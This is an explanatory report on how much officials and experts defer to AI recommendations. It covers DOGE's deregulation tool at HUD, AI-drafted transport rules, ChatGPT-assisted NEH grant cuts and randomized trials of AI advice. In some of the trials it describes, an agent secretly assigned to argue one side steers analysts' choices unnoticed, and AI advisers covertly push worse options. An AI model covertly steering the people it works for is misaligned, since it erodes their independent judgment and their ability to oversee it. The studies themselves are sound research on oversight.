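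One HUD employee, whom the Post did not name, said that the software had wrongly judged some regulations to go beyond the statute because "the AI read the language wrong". If this account is accurate, at least one reviewer compared the recommendations with the law and caught mistakes. The account can't be used to estimate a detection rate, because nobody has reported how many such mistakes the software made or how many of them other reviewers missed. It is also unknown whether the employee's corrections survived the later discussions with the DOGE team.

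HUD told the Post the aim was "not to replace the judgement, discretion and expertise of staff" but to add to the process. A White House spokesperson said the work was at an early stage and nobody had approved a single plan. Both statements are compatible with the documents, which gave staff the power to disagree. But even a sincere intention to preserve staff judgment doesn't show how much judgment staff used.

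It is unknown whether HUD changed any rule on the tool's advice. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that neither the documents nor the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules, could settle the question. HUD's public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool, and its press office did not answer FedScoop's questions. Marcus reports in *DOGE plans to use AI to identify 50% of 200,000 federal regulations* that DOGE's slides credit the tool with "100% of deregulations" at another agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. DOGE was promoting the tool when it made this claim, and no agency records have emerged to support it.

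There is better evidence of completed repeals at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Democracy Forward says the department released records confirming that it had used AI to repeal guidance documents. Guidance generally doesn't bind the public as regulations do, so agencies can withdraw it with fewer steps and less outside scrutiny.

### The withheld prompts

Democracy Forward asked HUD for its communications about AI on 15 August 2025 and later sued HUD and three other agencies over this and similar requests. In their formal answer of 30 January, OPM's *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), the agencies admitted that they had not ruled on the requests by the time of the lawsuit, but denied breaking the law. The case is about access to records, so a win for Democracy Forward would not show that any repeal was unlawful or that staff had failed to review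 it.

HUD released some files and withheld more than 100 others. Harper, in *The Classifieds*, a newsletter on government secrecy, reported that HUD had stretched an exemption for officials' internal deliberations to cover prompts and "deliberative AI input". John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told WIRED that the exemption exists to let officials speak candidly to each other, and that computers are not entitled to candour. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, was more sympathetic to HUD because people often work through a problem over several prompts, which he considers largely deliberative.

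One withheld file's title mentions an economic analysis "defined" by GPT and seems to include the date 10 November 2025. If so, the DOGE team was still working with AI months after the July slides. Langmack's LinkedIn profile now lists him as executive director of deregulation AI at the White House budget office, where he could take the approach to other departments.

With the prompts, outsiders could rerun the analysis and see how readily it recommended deletion, but they still couldn't see everything that shaped the advice. Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* points out that SweetREX runs mainly on Google's Gemini, and that the government is unlikely to know fully how Google trained that model. The completed spreadsheets would be more useful than the prompts for testing the reviewers. Copies of the 11 spreadsheets attached to Langmack's email, with the staff's responses filled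 in, would show which recommendations the staff rejected and why.

### AI drafts at the transport department and in the Emirates

ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use AI to write new rules as well as repeal old ones, based on meeting notes, a named lawyer's messages to colleagues and interviews with six employees. In December 2025, a presenter showed more than 100 staff how Google's Gemini could draft a proposed rule. One attendee recalled him saying that it could do 80% to 90% of the work. Another employee took him to mean that staff would "proofread this machine product". The sample draft seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. Any rule writer would spot that omission, but an outdated safety threshold in otherwise fluent text would be much harder to catch.

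The meeting notes are the strongest evidence of how carefully the department's leaders wanted staff to review drafts. In them, Gregory Zerzan, the general counsel, says the department didn't need a very good rule: "We want good enough." He wanted a rule to go from idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, with Gemini producing the first version in 20 minutes. Thirty days might be enough to check one rule properly, but Zerzan also spoke of "flooding the zone", and the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys. Reviewers told to accept "good enough" drafts might also notice as many flaws as before but let more of them through.

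One employee briefed on the matter said that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on it. ProPublica does not say who reviewed the draft, how long they had or what they changed. Comparing Gemini's first version with the published rule could show the changes, but only if someone kept the first version. Two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical of Zerzan's claim that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

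In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and public services. According to the Dubai Media Office, the new AI system will regularly suggest changes to legislation. Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* reports that officials project it could speed up law-making by as much as 70%. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government has committed in a white paper to human oversight and to putting coherent, clear law ahead of "faster law". These are still plans, and officials do not seem to have published a list of the system's suggestions, what the people approving them saw, how long they took, or which suggestions they refused or amended.

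### Humanities grants and a court record

The best record of how officials used AI output comes from a case about grants rather than rules. In early April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research and writing, cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and writers sued, so the court could draw on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. No such evidence is available for most of what happened at HUD.

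Normally, peer reviewers, staff and a council of private citizens assess an application before the NEH's chair decides. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) cites testimony that chairs accept the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trust peer review. This high approval rate is easy to defend because several experts have evaluated each proposal before the chair signs.

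The grant cancellations went through no such process. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, relied on information from subordinates when he cancelled the grants, according to the Free Speech Center. The termination notices went out over three days. McMahon found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over which grants to end, although no statute gave them that power. CBS News reported that DOGE staff acknowledged flagging grants without examining any applications and using ChatGPT to help produce reasons for ending them. They also used it to sort the grants, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. The law firm LCW notes evidence that officials presumed Biden-era grants were open to termination, much as HUD's instructions made removal the default for flagged rules.

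Two steps could count as human ratification here. McDonald, who had the formal authority, approved cancellations that DOGE officials had selected. Those officials had relied on ChatGPT's answers without reading the applications, even though reading them was the obvious way to find out whether an answer was wrong. Neither step added the kind of checking that peer review had provided when the NEH awarded the grants.

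McMahon held that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters. She did not condemn the use of AI as such in the ruling, and the legal tests for whether an official really decided are a separate matter.

It is also hard to tell how much ChatGPT influenced the outcome. The officials were already looking for grants to cut, and might have cancelled many of the same ones without it. If their spreadsheets preserve ChatGPT's answer for every grant, researchers could check how often officials cancelled grants it had not flagged or kept grants it had flagged. But close agreement would not prove that the officials followed ChatGPT, because a grant's description could have led both to the same conclusion.

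## Experiments that vary the recommendation

Nobody can see whether officials would have cancelled the same humanities grants without asking ChatGPT, but experiments can answer this kind of question. If researchers randomly assign the advice each person gets, the groups are alike on average in every other way, so a difference in their decisions that is too large to be chance must come from the advice.

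### Withholding the advice or reversing it

Suppose 200 officials each decide separately whether to repeal the stairwell rule. To measure the effect of advice, an experimenter gives 100 of them the AI system's recommendation to repeal and the other 100 only the case papers. If 80% of those who saw the recommendation vote to repeal, and 70% of the others do, the advice raised the share voting to repeal by 10 percentage points.

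The system looks unimportant on this evidence, but most of these officials wanted to repeal the rule anyway. To measure the influence of the recommendation, the experimenter gives all 200 the same papers and flips a coin to decide whether the system recommends repealing the rule or keeping it. Then

influence = share who repeal when the system recommends repeal − share who repeal when it recommends keeping the rule.

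If those shares are 80% and 30%, the influence is 50 percentage points. Even if advice that agreed with the officials barely changed the result, advice that disagreed with them could have changed it a great deal.

The formula can be used without knowing whether the rule should be repealed, so it also works for trade-offs such as the one between safety and rent. However, it can't distinguish a rubber stamp from justified deference.

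A court can often withhold advice from a random half of its cases, since judges decided cases without it before. Reversing the advice would mean giving a judge a recommendation about a real defendant that the tool did not make. Trials in real institutions therefore tend to withhold advice, while reversals are mostly done in simulated tasks. Reversal is less of a problem when both answers are defensible, because an AI system can then argue honestly for either.

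### An agent that took sides by coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) points out that people usually assume that those who hand work to an AI agent keep the important decisions for themselves. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial published in October 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused what, to analyse a dataset with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, and to recommend a policy. The work took about an hour.

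The client was a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service that about 40% of members had joined. Its board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%, and to end it otherwise. The board did not say how to measure productivity, so the analysts had to decide that, along with three other things.

| Choice | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
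| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Changes over time at enrolled and other farms | Levels at enrolled and other farms, adjusted for other differences |
| Farms to assess | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |

Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), a report in a Chinese AI news outlet. Together, the four could therefore put the service above or below the board's threshold.

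For each choice, and again for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told it to argue for that option, but to stay honest and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's views were assigned.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent's side 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, that figure would be about 50%. By the formula above, the influence was 72 points (86 − 14). The same result would occur if the coin flip settled 72% of the choices and the analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whatever the agent favoured. The agent would agree with them by chance on half of that 28%, which brings the total to 86% (72 + 14).

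KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one in 77% of the decisions. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

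The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Its lean at that stage shifted the result by 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. The data are roughly compatible with anything from no effect to 35 points. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the lean could lead analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, but the evidence for it is even weaker (p = 0.110).

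The analysts did not necessarily keep control of the recommendation, because the agent could influence it through the analysis, whether or not they listened to what it said about the recommendation itself. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, the agent's leans on the analytical choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The 82% might be lower in a new sample, because the four coin flips have 16 possible combinations and the trial had only 50 analysts.

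A minister who ratifies AI advice usually sees only the result of the analysis. If the system has counted builders' costs per flat rather than per building and left out buildings under four storeys, the minister may carefully weigh an estimate that those choices largely determined. An experiment that reversed only the final recommendation would not detect their influence. Testers would also have to vary the choices themselves, or have the system produce an estimate under each defensible option and see whether the minister's decision depends on which estimate the minister receives.

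When asked to justify their choices in writing, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

### How far to trust the analysts' trial

The analysts did nothing wrong by following the agent, because both options were always defensible and the agent had instructions to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The trial therefore shows that the analysts let the agent settle open questions, but not that they would have accepted a bad answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they just went along with it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, worries that an analysis can look sound and have correct code and calculations, yet depend on judgment calls that its author barely considered.

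The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result, and late registration does this less reliably. The delay matters mainly for results near the threshold of statistical significance, because the 72- and 53-point effects are so large that no reasonable choice of method is likely to remove them.

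The study used synthetic data and only one task. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. Their answers had no effect on real crops. A housing official with 20 years in fire safety might hold an opinion about stairwells more firmly than these analysts held theirs about crop yields.

When the researchers ran the agent without orders to take sides, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ordinary agents evidently have leanings too, which makes it fairer to judge them by one that had such orders. Their leanings aren't assigned at random, though, so if 20 departments use the same model, its habits may push all 20 in the same direction, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

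The agent may still have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. However, only 11 people worked without AI, and they had chosen to do so. The percentages correspond to 6 of those 11 people and 3 of the 50 who used AI. People who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, habits or patience, so the comparison can't show how many flaws the agent prevented. An agent could also make an analysis more competent but less the analyst's own, and a reviewer who looked only for errors would approve of the change.

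### A judge with and without the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran an experiment in which a judge received release recommendations for a random half of real court cases. Soon after an arrest, the judge decides whether the person must deposit cash to be released or can sign a promise to return, called a signature bond. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these scores into a recommendation.

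Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. The judge's decision matched the PSA recommendation in 75.5% of cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by only 5.6 points, and the judge would have reached most of the matching decisions without it. An auditor who had only the 75.5% figure might think that the tool was steering the court.

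| PSA recommendation | Judge required cash without seeing it | Judge required cash after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |

The advice pushed the judge towards cash bail in some cases and away from it in others. These effects almost cancelled out, so the overall rate of cash bail was 25% in one group and 26% in the other. A department that compared only its total number of repeals before and after buying an AI system could miss the system's influence in the same way.

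Ben-Michael and colleagues also found a way to tell whether the advice made the judge more accurate. This is usually hard because nobody sees how a person held on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomly assigning the advice solves part of the problem, because the groups with and without it should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released.

Suppose each group has 100 defendants. Without advice, the judge gives signature bonds to 70, of whom 55 behave and 15 don't. With advice, the judge gives them to 72, of whom 58 behave and 14 don't. Three more well-behaved people get signature bonds, so three fewer must face unnecessary cash bail, even though nobody knows how many face it. One fewer person misbehaves on a signature bond. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the advice prevents four mistakes per 100 cases.

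This reasoning assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That would be false if, for example, the judge told defendants their scores and some behaved better out of fear. The reasoning also assumes that advice in one case doesn't change decisions in later cases. A judge who learned how the tool scores defendants could apply the same rule when the score was missing, which would make the tool's effect look too small. The researchers used only first-arrest cases to make this less likely.

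The real trial found no significant improvement in accuracy, although the judge followed the tool slightly more often when it was visible.

Researchers can also use the same data to estimate what would have happened if the court had adopted every recommendation, without letting the tool decide any cases. Outcomes are missing only where the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, which was 7% to 9% of cases. A researcher can get a best and a worst case for the tool by assuming first that all of those people would have behaved, then that none would. The actual method narrows the range further by combining the two groups.

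Following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. For violent crime, the PSA's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. By that measure the judge added value, unlike most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied. The results may differ because the tools, the cities and the cut-offs for recommending detention were different, and the Dane County result depends heavily on how one court behaved.

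The answer also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. With violent crime as the outcome, the data favour the judge over the tool if unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in violence. With missed court dates as the outcome, unnecessary cash bail would have to be at least 1.63 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a missed date. Someone who cares much more about missed court dates than about unnecessary cash bail would find the comparison inconclusive.

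The team also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs. It too was harsher and less accurate than the judge, but models have improved greatly since then, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. The data come from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method rather than as final results. A later randomised trial in Utah, which *Triage Score* (2026) uses to assess and improve the PSA, will help show whether Dane County was unusual.

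A small effect would not be surprising. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on AI in criminal courts and concludes that these tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Kentucky saw a larger change, a 15-point rise in lenient decisions, but there a law backed the advice.

### Advice that fits what officials already think

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in public-sector roles follow algorithms more than they follow human experts. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. In two experiments with citizens and a third that repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it was attributed to the algorithm.

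Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret this as evidence against automation bias, but they tested only a narrow form of it, in which people follow an algorithm more often than an expert. People who give too much weight to any confident prediction would follow both equally often, and the definition used here covers that case as well. The experiments therefore give little reason to fear AI advice more than a consultant's, but they don't show that officials check either one properly.

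The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias. If they are right, the same civil servants might have behaved differently a few years earlier or later.

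In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Officers like these would correct some of the system's mistakes, but they would also ignore it when it was right and they were wrong. Their agreement with the system would reflect their own opinions more than its advice.

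The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with help from an AI system that was either fair or discriminatory. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

On that dimension, their approval did not depend on the merits, so they acted as a rubber stamp would. But discrimination is often invisible in a single case. Rejecting one qualified woman is much weaker evidence of it than rejecting 40 out of 50 when similar men get through, so an overseer who sees one file at a time may have no fair chance to notice. A policy recommendation can be easier to check, because the official can read the whole rule and ask whom it would exclude.

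### Explanations and the willingness to say "I don't know"

An explanation could help an approver find a flaw or just make the recommendation more convincing. Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and her colleagues tested this with 228 evaluators who screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation with no explanation, and some saw one with a written explanation.

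Evaluators with AI help were 19 points more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it advised rejection. Both groups with AI did better than people working alone, judged against detailed expert assessments. But the explanations increased compliance without further improving the choices, and they may have led evaluators to reject more of the promising ideas.

In contrast, explanations did not change the Dutch officers' trust in the system. An officer with strong opinions about where crime happens may not need the system's reasons, whereas someone quickly screening a dozen unfamiliar inventions may welcome them. Most ministers who receive a bulk list of AI recommendations are probably more like the screeners, so adding an explanation to each row is not a safe way to get more careful review.

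AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know enough to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered hard questions and could always decline. The researchers had chosen questions that the AI got wrong. When the AI's answers were available, people almost never declined, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, but were almost twice as confident.

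The drop in accuracy would be much smaller with an AI that was usually right. The reluctance to decline matters more for ratification, because a ratifying body can often send a proposal back for more evidence, and sometimes should. A fluent recommendation could make that seem unnecessary. Participants were more cautious when they were rewarded for right answers and penalized for wrong ones, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

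Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues. The 233 participants rated four options for a financial or emotional problem, talked to an AI adviser and then rated the options again. One adviser was neutral, and two secretly promoted a worse option. The secret promoters shifted preferences towards that option by up to 38 points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Rating the options before hearing any advice did not protect participants from this influence.

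### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between these experiments comes from how they measure influence. The analysts' 72 points and the judge's 5.6 points are on different scales, because the analysts' experiment reversed the advice and the judge's withheld it. An analyst who never saw the agent's advice would still have matched its random lean half the time, so on the scale used in Dane County, the agent raised agreement from 50% to 86%, or by 36 points.

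| Experiment | Who decided | Agreement that the advice added |
|---|---|---|
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | 50 analysts of a fictional cooperative | 36 points |
| Lane and colleagues | 228 screeners of innovations | 19 points |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | A judge in real bail cases | 5.6 points |

A large gap remains. The judge had made this kind of decision many times, had other information about each case and could form an opinion without the score, but most of the analysts probably had no opinion on how to weight farms until the agent offered one. An official who has never thought about stairwells is in the same position as the analysts, and on a new subject a whole board might be in that position too.

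The analysts abandoned their initial opinions 60% of the time when the agent objected, so having an opinion first is only partial protection. But changing one's mind after a good argument can be the right response.

The experiments had conflicting results on expertise. Experience, education and self-rated skill did not reliably reduce the agent's influence on the analysts, according to IT之家, though a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which manipulated listing prices shifted estate agents' valuations as much as undergraduates', even though the estate agents averaged seven to nine years of experience. In another study it cites, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer help, and the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they had the help.

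In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) observed the opposite among 20 professionals who thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. People who delegated more finished more of the test but more often produced invalid solutions, and experts were more likely to break up the task and check the agent's work. The study was small and not randomised.

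One possible explanation is that experts have an advantage when the advice contains a mistake, but not when it concerns a choice between reasonable options or a number that nobody can determine precisely. If so, a lawyer should be good at catching a misread statute in a repeal recommendation, but as likely as anyone else to be swayed by the value the system assigns to safety.

Stakes and the quality of the advice probably matter too. The Dane County judge faced real consequences and had a tool that did worse on its own, so ignoring it did little harm. The analysts had an agent that argued well for defensible options, so resisting it would not have made their work more correct. But people don't always know how good the advice they get is. The participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments couldn't tell that the AI was wrong every time, so they followed it.

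No single estimate of how much people follow AI recommendations will therefore apply to every ratifying body. A department that wants to know how much its own officials follow them has to run the experiment with those officials and the kind of proposal they ratify.

### From individuals to committees

All of these experiments studied people who decided alone. A committee could follow AI advice more or less than its members would individually, depending on how they handle disagreement.

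Suppose five analysts sit on a committee, the agent favours the same option with all of them, and each independently goes along with it 86% of the time. If they vote without discussion, the majority will follow the agent 98% of the time. Voting strengthens the agent's influence because a lone dissenter is outvoted.

Now suppose that any member who prefers the other option can always persuade the rest by making the case for it that the agent left out. The committee then follows the agent only when all five members do, which happens 47% of the time. The individual results are compatible with both committees. Real committees also have chairs who speak first, members who assume that someone else has read the appendix, and staff who have already endorsed the recommendation, and none of these were present when the analysts did the experiment in their browsers.

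Experiments on committees need far more people. If committees approve a policy 65% of the time when the AI favours it and 35% when it doesn't, the AI's influence is 30 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an influence of that size, a researcher needs about 80 committees that each decide once. With five members each, that is about 400 people, eight times as many as in the analysts' trial.

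A real board could instead serve as its own comparison by receiving the AI system's recommendation for a random half of its proposals. At 20 proposals a year, it would take four years to reach 80 decisions. By then, some members would have left, the remaining members might have learned to guess the missing recommendations, and the department would have replaced the AI model several times. Mock boards of retired officials could review old proposals in a few weeks, but they would know that their votes had no real effect.

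## Measuring deliberation from minutes, transcripts and amendments

Most boards and committees will never take part in an experiment, but they usually keep minutes, and some keep transcripts or successive drafts. Suppose two committees each approve an AI-drafted housing rule by five votes to none. In the first, the chair thanks the staff and calls the vote. In the second, one member asks where a cost figure came from and another asks for a version that exempts tall buildings. The committee waits a week for fire data, and a member who had opposed the rule supports it once the exemption is added. Both committees have an overturn rate of zero, so an outsider would need the written record to learn that the second one asked questions, considered an alternative, requested information, changed the text and changed a member's mind.

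Some researchers grade the quality of what people say in minutes and transcripts. Others count what people do, such as requesting information or amending a draft. Grades are a poor guide to whether a body is a rubber stamp, and counts are somewhat better.

### Grading speeches

The best-known grading scheme is the Discourse Quality Index. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (*Measuring Political Deliberation*, 2003) based it on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that people should settle what to do by giving reasons that everyone affected could accept. A coder divides a debate into speeches and picks out those that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what the body should or should not decide. The coder scores only these speeches, in seven categories.

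Imagine a committee considering an AI-drafted rule that would allow narrower stairwells. "We should adopt it," says the chair. "Narrower stairs leave room for more flats, so we can house more people. They also cut building costs, so rents can fall for the poorest families, who hold these estates together. The fire service has made a valuable point about evacuation, and we have listened." A second member asks whether the AI's evidence covered buildings with only one staircase, and the staff admit that it didn't. A third member says, "Then leave those buildings out," and the committee agrees.

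| Category | Codes | Chair | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 cut off or disturbed by an interruption, 1 normal | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 no reason, 1 reason not linked to the demand, 2 one complete link, 3 two or more | 3 | 0 |
| Content of justification | 0 mentions a group's interests, 1 neutral, 2a greatest good, 2b helping the worst off | 0 and 2b | 1 |
| Respect for groups | 0 only negative, 1 neither, 2 something positive | 2 | 1 |
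| Respect for others' demands | Same codes as for groups | Not coded | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 ignored, 1 disparaged, 2 neutral, 3 valued | 3 | 0 |
| Constructive politics | 0 holds position, 1 compromise outside the agenda, 2 compromise within it | 0 | 2 |

Steenbergen and colleagues added the level of justification, respect for groups, and a point for any appeal to the common good to get one overall score. The chair gets 6 out of 6 for a speech that changed nothing. The third member, whose proposal kept the rule from applying to the buildings where it could do the most harm, gets 1. A more generous coder might give 3, because an unstated reason counts if everyone present clearly understood it. The second member, whose question exposed the gap, gets no score because the index is used to score only demands.

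The index was designed for debates in which people argue for and against something, but people who ratify proposals spend much of their time asking questions. It also doesn't measure sincerity, which nobody can observe, or the substance of the arguments, so a speaker who repeats an AI system's misreading of a statute could still get the top score for justification.

To check whether the scores depend on who does the scoring, two of the index's inventors separately coded a five-hour debate on women's issues in the House of Commons in 1998. They identified the same 56 speeches with demands and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. Some of that agreement was easy, since both gave every speech the same code for participation and for constructive politics. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

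*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The coders agreed on the level of justification in 73% of speeches. Chance would have produced about 30% agreement, so kappa was 0.62, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is respectable, but coders who did not invent the index may find it harder to apply. Bächtiger and Lindell also point out that researchers have never established which scores count as high or low quality, so an auditor has no pass mark.

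### Language models as coders

Trained people can take weeks to code one debate, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Bosley (2025), in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, found that models scored speeches about as reliably as human annotators, and that showing them more than 25 to 50 worked examples helped little. An earlier version (Bosley 2024) tested models on about 1,000 speeches from the US Congress, and the best model was off by about 0.43 points on average. Bosley considered an error of 1 point equivalent to a good human coder in that version. This standard is lenient for participation, which has only two codes, and for respect for groups, which has three.

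*Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, compared a panel of four models with two trained people on 200 House of Commons speeches about public safety. Its main statistic, AC1, is another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and it stays high when most speeches deserve the same code.

| Category | The two people (AC1) | The models and the lead coder (AC1) | The two people (kappa) |
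|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

The models could nearly replace a human coder if agreement is measured with AC1. But the two human coders barely agreed beyond chance when measured with kappa, so matching them is a modest achievement. Kappa can understate agreement when almost every speech gets the same code, as happened with respect for groups. The coders really did disagree about counterarguments, though, as one gave the top code to 48% of the speeches and the other gave it to 1%. Liu blames the wording of the code rather than the models.

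Human and model coders both agree less about how well speakers justify their positions than about how respectful they are, although justification matters more for testing ratification. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) had six models score 100 transcripts from committees of the Israeli parliament. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement with one another was only 0.08 on level of justification, a category from the original Discourse Quality Index (DQI). It was 0.79 on respect and civility, a category from a separate set that a model had derived from academic papers. Two human annotators in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) showed the same pattern, with a kappa of 0.19 on justification and 0.64 on respect.

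Jang and colleagues also tested whether good scores mean that participants were listening. They had AI agents play Korean citizens in policy debates. In ordinary debates, 47% of the agents changed sides. None did in debates where the researchers stated each agent's position at the start or had the agent argue for it. Those debates scored slightly higher than the ordinary ones for justification (1.98 out of 3, compared with 1.94) and much higher for respect (1.95 out of 2, compared with 1.25).

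Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, found a similar gap between the form of a discussion and its effect. Groups of five AI agents scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated index of debate quality, nearly the same as the 2.98 for people in a European citizens' debate. But discussion did much less to make the agents' reasoning consistent. Flechtner measured this with the Deliberative Reason Index, which uses surveys before and after a discussion. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, a researcher calculates how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings do. The index is then

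1 − 2 × the average gap between the two correlations.

If two members' ratings correlate at 0.8 but their rankings at 0.3, the gap is 0.5 and their score is 0. Discussion raised the index by about 0.10 in human citizens' assemblies and by at most 0.03 among the AI agents.

These experiments with AI agents show that a transcript can score well even when participants talk without listening, but not how often that happens on human boards. A committee could take Flechtner's kind of survey before and after discussing an AI recommendation to reveal changes of mind that members never voiced. A higher score wouldn't prove independent judgment, though, because members who all absorbed the AI system's reasoning would also become more consistent.

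### Federal Reserve officials on the record

In October 1993, most members of the FOMC, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, discovered that transcripts of their meetings existed. Staff had taped the meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. They were, but staff had first transcribed them and archived the transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Researchers could therefore compare what members said before and after they learned that their words would be made public.

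*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) analysed 46,502 contributions to 149 meetings held between 1987 and 2006. The study used software to group words that tend to occur together into 40 topics, then measured how much each speaker said about each topic. The economy also changed after 1993, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. The study therefore compared the change among newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with the change among experienced ones. For example, if newer members' interjections fell from 10 a meeting to 6 while experienced members' fell from 10 to 9, this method would attribute the extra drop of 3 to publication.

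Meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more focused on numbers. In the first part, where members describe the economy and can prepare their remarks, newer members used more figures and covered more topics. In the second, where they respond to the chair's view on interest rates, they interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Publication seems to have made newer members prepare more and disagree less openly. Hansen and colleagues think the benefit was at least as large as the harm, because other members, especially the chair, Alan Greenspan, took up the newer members' topics more often than before. This is evidence that the newer members' remarks became more informative, but it doesn't show that the committee set better rates.

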